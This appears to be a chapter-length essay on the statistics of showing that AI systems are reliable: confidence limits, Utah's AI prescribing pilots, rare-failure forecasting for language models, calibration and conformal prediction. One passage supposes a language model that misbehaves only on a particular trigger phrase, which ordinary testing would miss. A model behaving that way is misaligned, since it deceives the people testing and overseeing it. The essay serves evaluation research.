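By the rule of three, if a system handles n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 cases without a failure and about 0.6% after 500. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on no more than one case in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without a failure.

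If the system has failed once, testers must instead find the rate at which the probability of one failure or none is 5%. The same method works for two failures or more:

| Cases tested | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure | Limit with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

A single failure raises the limit by more than half. Testers aiming for one in 10,000 who see one failure need about 47,400 cases in total instead of 30,000.

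The 95% means that a tester who calculates such limits for many systems will set at most about one in twenty too low. A particular system with a clean record does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below its limit, because that chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before anyone tested it.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026 a New York company, Nolla Health, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults in the state fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone, and the app can prescribe a cream or gel without an office visit. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe oral drugs. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review decisions afterwards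 for the next 400, and then check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sample as weekly, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes it as 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be 0.6%, or six patients in every thousand. If they then review only a 10% sample, they would have to find no errors in the sample from nearly 300,000 further prescriptions before they could put the upper limit on the error rate at one in 10,000.

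The pilot does not require a clean record. According to ABC News, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state before it can move to the next stage. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, although the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. A system that physicians would overrule 5% of the time in the long run has about a 62% chance of passing, and one they would overrule 10% of the time has about a 6% chance. The target screens out bad systems fairly well, but meeting it does not show that the true rate is below 5%. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At a disagreement rate of 4%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%, so a clean record is realistic only if "failure" means something more serious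 than disagreement.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is stricter, but in the first stage it hardly tests the AI. Physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it, so the absence of harm shows only that the physicians and the AI together were safe. In the second stage, patients start using prescriptions before anyone has approved them. The company calls acne treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". That is a sensible reason to start there, but it means that most of the reassurance comes from experience with the drugs rather than from the few hundred patients in the pilot.

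Utah had already authorised a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.24%. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The statement doesn't give the number of prescriptions, so a limit can't be calculated. The office considers it too early for firm conclusions.

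### Predicting the next cases

A patient may want a more direct answer, namely the probability that the system will be right next time. Bayes' theorem supplies one, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before any testing. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The chance that the next *m* cases all succeed after *n* successes is the average chance of *n* + *m* successes in a row, divided by the average chance of *n*:

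∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a single further case the result is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace famously applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

After 500 prescriptions without an error, the next one has a 99.8% chance of being right. The chance that the next 500 are all right is only about one half, and for the next 10,000 it is below 5%. Whether the record justifies trust therefore depends on how many future prescriptions are at issue. A patient can have an excellent reason to rely on their own prescription even though a regulator has almost no reason to expect a year without errors.

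With a uniform prior, after *n* tests without a failure, there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n*+1)), which is almost the same as the limit from the rule of three. This agreement doesn't make the prior reasonable. A uniform prior gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time, which nobody would believe of software that a state is about to allow for use on patients. It also gives only a one in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low and very high rates, and raises the chance that a system repeats a long clean record from one half to about 71%.

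### What the calculations assume

The limit on the error rate applies to future cases only if they resemble the tested ones. They may not if patients or equipment change after the test, a problem called distribution shift. Even without such a change, the limit for all patients may not hold for a small group of them. If 5% of Nolla's first 500 patients had a particular skin condition, there would be only 25 of them, and even with no errors among those 25, the limit on the group's error rate would be 11%.

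The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 500 patients came from ten clinics, 50 from each, and results within a clinic had a correlation of 0.1 because each clinic used one camera. A common correction divides the number of patients by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 patients then count as about 85 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. Repeat prescriptions for one patient raise the same problem, because a system that was right about a patient's skin one month will probably be right about it the next.

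How much a clean record proves depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If they notice only a share *d* of the errors, a clean record of *n* cases limits the failure rate to roughly 3/(*dn*), so the limit doubles if they miss half. Physicians who see the AI's proposal before forming their own opinion may approve it too easily. In the third stage of the Utah pilot, a physician will review every reported side effect, but a patient whose cream does nothing may stop using the app without reporting it.

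Finally, the system has to stay the same. A developer who repairs a fault creates a new system, and the earlier successful tests count only to the extent that the repair left other behavior unchanged. Engineers can recover part of the record by running the new version on the old cases and comparing the outputs. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026) requires a written amendment, signed by all parties, for any change to the agreed methods and safety protocols. A new version of the underlying model would need fresh evidence whether or not it required an amendment.

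### Mistakes in the answer key

All of these calculations assume that testers know which answers are right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the coding tool Codex, ended with 49 of the 50 answers correct.

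Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and the team wanted to avoid having another language model decide whether two formulas matched. Even so, an automated check after the final runs found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so grading against a single answer would have marked a reasonable alternative wrong. The team accepted the conventions that the agents had used and warned that other ambiguities might remain.

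Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 98%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time will seem to be wrong about 3% of the time, and two thirds of its apparent failures will be errors in the key. Nobody can use such a key to show that a system fails on fewer than one case in 10,000. Even after every error in the key is corrected, one failure in a small test of 50 problems is compatible with a failure rate of 9% on problems of the same kind.

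A faulty answer key can also make a system look better than it is. If the system and the experts make the same mistake, the answer counts as correct and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Testers who recheck only the answers marked wrong will find only the errors in the key that lower the score. Checking a random sample of the answers marked correct as well would show how common these shared mistakes are.

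The Utah pilots judge AI systems by comparing their decisions with physicians'. Doctronic's system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to the company's account in Deseret News (2026). That amounts to four disagreements, which would put the upper limit on the disagreement rate at 1.8%, but the physician may have been wrong in any of the four. ABC News reports that two physicians independently review each prescription in the first stage of Nolla's pilot. It would be useful to publish how often those two disagree, because that would show roughly how much disagreement with the AI is normal.

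Utah deals with the problem partly by examining each disagreement individually. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that reviewers rate the risk in each case with an established scoring procedure, and that ratings in the first months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who wanted the pilot suspended immediately. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. Physician approval is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but by itself it isn't evidence that the later stages will be safe.

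### Failures too rare to test for

A few hundred or a few thousand cases are usually enough to measure how often a common error occurs. IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with the disease, a rate that a trial of 819 patients could measure fairly well. Engineers reached the limits of testing much earlier in aviation, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure. One computer would need about 340,000 years to run that long, and a thousand computers running in parallel would need more than three centuries.

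Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways around the problem, including having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail together only about once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so simply multiplying their failure rates is not valid. Showing that the versions are independent enough would take about as much testing as showing the reliability directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that measurement could not establish failure rates this low.

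Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing, unless there was strong evidence in its favour beforehand. Anyone who sees a system run for a thousand hours and is confident it will run for a billion must therefore have had almost all of that confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and experience with similar products. They thought that combining these sources helped, but not nearly enough, and that engineers should design systems knowing that nobody could validate claims of such high reliability.

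Cars have a less extreme target, but testing still falls short. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly than human-driven ones, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone, and would also need other methods and rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

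None of this shows that a system with a good record is unsafe. A self-driving car may be far safer than human drivers long before anyone can prove it, and people may die in the meantime because it is not on the road. For medical AI, testing before release can justify a patient's trust that a common error is unlikely, but not that the system will never make a rare and catastrophic one.

### Adding evidence about the design

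If most of the confidence in a very reliable system has to come from evidence other than testing, it matters how assessors include that evidence in the calculation. Few people can honestly state a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, therefore asked experts for much less, such as their confidence that the failure rate was below a particular value. An assessor then uses the prior that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion among all those that fit this answer. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference.

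Suppose engineers know enough about a system's design to be 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 100,000 cases, and the state requires no more than one failure in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the state's limit, where a long clean record is hardest to tell from that of a system that fails once in 100,000 cases. About 8,300 clean cases then raise the confidence that the system meets the requirement to 95%, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. If the engineers are only 50% sure at the start, they need about 32,700 clean cases, so the design evidence saves no testing.

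Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) developed a related method in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. It starts from the probability that a program has no faults. If this is 50%, a program with a clean record has at least an 83% chance of handling the same number of cases again without failing, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. If it is 90%, the chance is at least 97%. Both figures are much higher than the even odds that come from a uniform prior.

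It can be reasonable to believe that a short, carefully checked program has no faults, but not that a neural network that reads photographs has none, since every such network makes some mistakes. Developers can sometimes rule out a particular kind of mistake by design, however. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla's system can only choose from treatment pathways that were approved in advance. If ordinary code enforces this restriction, engineers can inspect the code and be nearly certain that the system won't prescribe a drug that is not on the list, without testing it on 30,000 patients. They still have to measure how often it picks the wrong treatment from the list.

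### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Rare failures matter more for language models because so many people use these systems. A failure with a probability of one in a million would probably not occur in a test with 1,000 questions, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour developers never saw is likely to become prominent after release. Counting failures doesn't show how rare they are if the sample is too small. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that such a sample will almost always contain no failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

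Testers can learn more from each question, though, because a language model usually chooses its answers partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of a harmful answer to a given question, even if the model refused on the first attempt. They could estimate this probability by asking the question many times, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of a particular answer. Two questions that the model refused could have very different risks, such as one in a hundred and one in a million.

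Jones and colleagues looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added questions. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They then extended the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. Hydrologists use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of measurements.

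One set of forecasts, about instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the question-set sizes tried in this experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That difference is valuable because a forecast that is too low falsely reassures developers.

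These forecasts assume that the riskiest questions in a small test are a guide to the still riskier ones outside it. A model that misbehaves only when it reads one particular phrase could show no sign of this in 900 ordinary questions. The team also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the experiments did not test what happens when users change their questions or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. The largest sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, still far smaller than the billions of questions that a popular model receives.

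Later work tries to measure rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights so that it produced a chosen failure much more often, then corrected for the change, a method called importance sampling. If the altered model writes a certain harmful text 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate applied to a single fixed prompt.

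*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a model has a one in ten chance of getting from each of nine stages to the next, testers can measure each step with a modest sample and multiply the results to get one in a billion. Some earlier methods searched for inputs that led to the rarest outputs, but often found none and returned an estimate of zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of the testing to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so in this case looking inside the model makes testing more efficient.

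All of these methods require testers to define the failure before testing. Testers can estimate how often a model will give instructions for a particular poison, but not how often it will do something harmful that nobody has thought of.

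## What does calibration testing add?

A failure rate is an average over everyone who receives a result, so it can't tell a patient with a negative result from IDx-DR whether their photograph was an easy case or a borderline one. A system that gave each patient a probability might put one patient's risk of missed disease at 1% and another's at 15%. By the earlier comparison with *c*/*L*, the cost of a second examination divided by the loss from a missed case, the patient at 1% would want a second examination only if the loss were more than 100 times the cost, and the patient at 15% would want one if it were more than about seven times the cost. These probabilities help only if they are right, which calibration testing measures.

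### Three meanings of calibration

Calibration has three meanings. In statistics, it is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In metrology, the science of measurement, technicians calibrate an instrument by comparing its readings with a standard. For example, they put known weights on a scale. Researchers who study how people use computers call trust calibrated when people rely on a system more in cases where it is more likely to be right.

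A patient could benefit from all three kinds of calibration. Calibrated probabilities show how much risk remains after a result. Regular instrument calibration gives the patient reason to believe that the system in the clinic still works as it did in the trial. Calibrated trust depends on the patient's behaviour, since someone who ignores a stated risk of 15% gains nothing from its accuracy. From here on, "calibration" alone means statistical calibration.

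Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, apply metrology to medical software. They compare reference cases, which have known correct answers, to standard weights, and periodic retesting to recalibrating an instrument. They compare the gap between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy to an instrument's systematic error, as when a scale always reads 50 grams too high. They also want every result to be traceable to a documented source. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested the measures they propose.

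The comparison with a scale has limits. A scale that is right at one kilogram and at two will almost certainly be right at one and a half, but a neural network can be right about two similar photographs and wrong about a third. Repeating a test on stored photographs also reveals only changes in the software, because an unchanged program normally gives the same answers. A clinic needs new photographs, and someone to establish the correct diagnoses, to notice a dirty lens or a change in the patients. Zabolotnii and colleagues do ask for new reference cases, which makes their recalibration much more expensive than checking a scale with a known weight.

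### Measuring calibration

Let *p*(*X*) be the probability of disease that a system states for a patient with data *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *v* that it states,

P(*Y* = 1 | *p*(*X*) = *v*) = *v*.

For systems that choose among several answers, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same condition to the system's confidence in its chosen answer.

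Few patients receive exactly the same probability, so testers put similar probabilities into bins and compare the average stated risk in each bin with the share of patients who are ill. A reliability diagram plots the stated risk horizontally and the observed share vertically. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean that the system underestimates the risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

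ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed share − average stated risk|.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 patients one of two probabilities:

| Stated risk | Patients | Patients who are ill | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 30% | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The ECE is only 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, even though all 200 people in the high-risk group received a figure that was 15 percentage points too low. If a treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 40%, all of them should get it, but none would. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

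An ECE of zero can be worse. Since 130 of the 1,000 patients are ill, a system that tells everybody 13% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no help in deciding whom to treat. The Brier score exposes this weakness because it measures the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave the ill 100% and the healthy 0% would score zero.

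| What the system tells patients | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 30% | 0.03 | 0.092 |
| 13% for everybody | 0 | 0.113 |
| 5% or 45% | 0 | 0.088 |

The miscalibrated system beats the useless one because it separates low-risk from high-risk patients. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard decomposition of the score as uncertainty, minus resolution, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is, and resolution measures how well the system separates patients. For the system in the first row, this gives 0.1131 − 0.0256 + 0.0045 = 0.092. Correcting the 30% figure to 45% removes the 0.0045 penalty and leaves the resolution unchanged.

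Another defect of the ECE is that it can change greatly when a system's predictions barely change. Suppose half of a group is ill and a system gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill. If the system instead gave 50.1% to exactly those who are ill and 49.9% to the others, an ECE calculated without bins would jump from zero to almost 0.5, although the system would have become far more informative. With bins, the result depends partly on where testers draw the boundaries. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, survey alternatives that avoid such jumps, but none yet has all the properties they would like.

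Calibration is still valuable because it lets people use a stated probability directly. Gopalan and Hu explain that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to act as if it were the true probability. The patient can therefore compare the stated risk with *c*/*L* without understanding how the system works.

### Groups hidden by an average

That guarantee holds only on average. Suppose a system tells 400 patients that their risk is 20%. Half belong to a group in which 10% are ill, and the other half to a group in which 30% are ill. Altogether 20 + 60 = 80 of the 400 are ill, which is 20%, so the estimate is calibrated overall, but it is wrong by ten percentage points for each group.

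*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a possible real example from northern Israel, a model of deaths after stroke that was fitted to 487 patients without information on whether they were Jewish or Arab. The model predicted 41 deaths, and 41 patients died. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. With so few deaths, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

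*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a system to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list. The groups may overlap, as do women, people over 70, and women over 70 with diabetes. An algorithm looks for a group and a range of predictions where the stated and observed risks differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It moves those predictions towards the observed risk and repeats until no such gap remains. In the example of the 400 patients, it would replace 20% with about 10% for one group and 30% for the other. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applied the method to predictions of emergency hospital admissions, with a tolerance of one percentage point, and ignored groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample.

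No algorithm can be calibrated for every conceivable group. One such group consists of exactly the patients who will turn out to be ill, and calibration within it would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that are large enough and that a computer can identify from the available data. If a risk factor is missing from the records, patients who have it are averaged in with those who don't.

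Finer calibration also needs many more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) discusses a result that the number required grows roughly with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which developers got better calibration within groups when they used all their data for training and ordinary calibration than when they reserved some for a separate multicalibration step.

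The method also depends on trustworthy figures for each group. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes an early model whose developers used multicalibration to match its predictions to reported death rates by age and sex. They had planned to do the same for patients with other illnesses, but dropped the plan because they had doubts about the published data.

### Correcting overconfidence

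Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. One likely reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, even if this makes it too confident about new cases.

They recommended a simple correction, temperature scaling. A network first gives each possible answer *k* a raw score *z*ₖ and then converts the scores into probabilities. Developers divide every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, before this conversion:

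probability of answer *k* = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

With two possible answers and scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the preferred answer a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 88%. Developers choose the *T* that best fits cases they have kept out of training. Changing *T* does not change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. In one image-recognition experiment, adjusting *T* alone reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

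The correction assumes that future cases come from the same source as those used to choose *T*. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when images change by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling worked well on slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration, though it also worsened with distortion. Many networks gave confident answers even for images that contained none of the objects they had learned to recognise. A low ECE at one clinic is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities will be right at a clinic with a different camera.

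### Language models on medical questions

Language models can state their confidence in words, and researchers can compare that confidence with the share of correct answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy), at 0.06, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

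The average ECE across the models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on 100 questions by chance, and the specialties may have differed in difficulty. But a gap this large is a good reason to report calibration for each specialty separately. Calibration can also fail on a narrower group of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which an otherwise cautious model gave an average confidence of 73% on cases that mixed signs of dementia and depression, but was right in four of nine trials.

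In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error of only 0.04 for GPT-5 on 500 ordinary questions. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in 19% of cases and stated an average confidence of 69%. The test is somewhat unfair, because the questions still contained all their original information, so a model that knew the missing answer would have found no true statement among the options. Even so, 69% confidence in mostly wrong answers shows that good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

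Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. For all the models in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, these probabilities had better Brier scores than the confidence the models stated in words. But users of commercial models often cannot see the probabilities, as Tahermazandarani and colleagues found with GPT-5.

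The models in these medical studies now have successors. On general questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated, so a hospital would have to test the version it intends to use. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

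### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Calibrated probabilities let an autonomous system decide which cases to handle alone. In the 1,000-patient example, a clinic could send everyone in the high-risk group to a doctor and let the system clear the other 800. Because the 5% risk assigned to those 800 is calibrated, the clinic can estimate before any follow-up that about 40 cases will be missed. If that is too many, it needs a system that can divide the 800 further by risk. If a system assigns every patient a 13% risk, the clinic can only refer all of them or none.

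The benefit therefore depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 44% of 2,816 English examination questions. It was wrong on only 10% of the fifth it was most confident about, but a person would then have had to answer the other 2,250 or so. Jais was wrong on 63% of questions overall and 45% of its most confident fifth. Temperature scaling had lowered its ECE to 0.042, mostly by making its confidence low on nearly every question, much like the system that gives everybody 13%.

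Boie and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold for answering also withholds more correct answers, so no single threshold suits every use. Some models' confidence varies too little for any threshold to work. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three inexpensive models to rate their confidence in skin diagnoses from one to five. The ratings were too high and barely varied with the difficulty of the 78 cases. Using them to decide which patients to refer would be close to choosing patients at random.

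### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose developers want the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and they have 99 cases with known answers. For each case, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new case, they score each possible answer the same way and include those with scores at or below the threshold.

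If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the patient's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, poorly calibrated or impossible to understand, which makes it attractive for black boxes.

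A poor model meets the guarantee by giving large sets. Mariya found that the rate at which sets contained the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 settings she tried. But at a target of 90%, Qwen's sets for the English questions contained 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter of the sets contained all four. When a set contained only one answer, it was right 87% of the time. The sets contained the right answer between 81% and 96% of the time, depending on the subject.

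The guarantee covers patients as a whole, not those who receive a particular result. If a system estimates every patient's risk of illness at 13% and the target is 85%, conformal prediction will normally give every patient the set "healthy". This is correct for 870 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the target, but it misses all 130 who are ill. Developers can avoid this failure by calculating separate thresholds for ill and healthy patients, but no such adjustment gives each individual a guarantee.

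### Showing users confidence or explanations

Even good probabilities have to be presented in a form people can use. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, participants could keep their own answer or switch to an AI system's. Some also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

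Participants who saw these figures adopted the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them adopted it about equally often at every confidence level. Showing confidence therefore calibrated people's trust, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and they did worse than the AI even on the cases where it was unsure. Referring doubtful cases to a person doesn't improve accuracy either if that person is no better at them than the AI.

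Zhang and colleagues then showed nine new participants a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the AI's prediction. These participants adopted the AI's answers about as often as people who saw no extra information, whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Nine people are far too few to establish that such explanations never help, and a result about income predictions may not apply to diagnosis.

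Later experiments give mixed support. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate after they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, while the type of explanation made no difference. By contrast, in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

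Explanations may help mainly when users can check them, which would explain why these results differ. People can compare cited evidence with the question, but a bar chart of contributions gives them little to check. Most patients could not check an explanation of a retinal photograph either, but they can understand that about one in 20 people with a result like theirs has the disease. However, none of these experiments tested patients making decisions about their own health.

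### What calibration can do for a single case

Patients want an explanation partly to find out whether their own result is wrong. A calibrated probability describes everyone who received the same figure, so it does not settle this. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain when another gives the same day 30%. Both can be right on average because they group the days differently. Similarly, a patient with a stated risk of 20% might get 10% from a system that took another fact into account. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration testing cannot show that either number is the patient's own true risk, though a system that better separates high-risk from low-risk patients will usually be a more reliable guide.

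Explanations have a similar problem. Even if a heat map shows that a program looked at the right part of the retina, the patient still does not know how often results with such heat maps are wrong. Somebody would have to count those errors, and developers could then use the count to improve the stated probability.

Explanations can still show that a particular answer rests on irrelevant evidence, which a probability cannot. The dermatologist who overruled a program for relying on pixels far from the lesion would have had the same reason to do so if the answer had carried a calibrated confidence of 90%. That figure means only that about one in ten such answers is wrong.

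A patient without a dermatologist's knowledge mainly has to decide whether to accept the result or have a second examination. A calibrated probability is more useful for this decision than an explanation, provided that the system separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients well and that the tests included enough people like this patient. If the patient finds the stated risk too high, a second examination can find an error even if no one can explain it.

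## Does it take explanation methods to show that the testing was adequate?

Some patients who don't need an explanation of their own result would still like to know that somebody has examined how the system works. Ferrario and Loi raise this as an objection to their own view. They imagine a patient who trusts an AI in the clinic because he has learned that developers used explanation methods to test it and calibrate its accuracy. The AI makes its decisions alone, so explanation seems to have given the patient a reason to trust the system itself.

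Ferrario and Loi reply that explanation methods can make debugging easier, but that testers can measure the finished system's reliability without them. If an explanation helps engineers find a fault, patients benefit from the repair, and only further testing can show that the repair worked. They therefore call explanation's contribution "indirect and inessential". They admit that physicians may find test results psychologically harder to accept without explanations. But they think it is a mistake to consider an explainable model tested on limited data more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more cases of more kinds.

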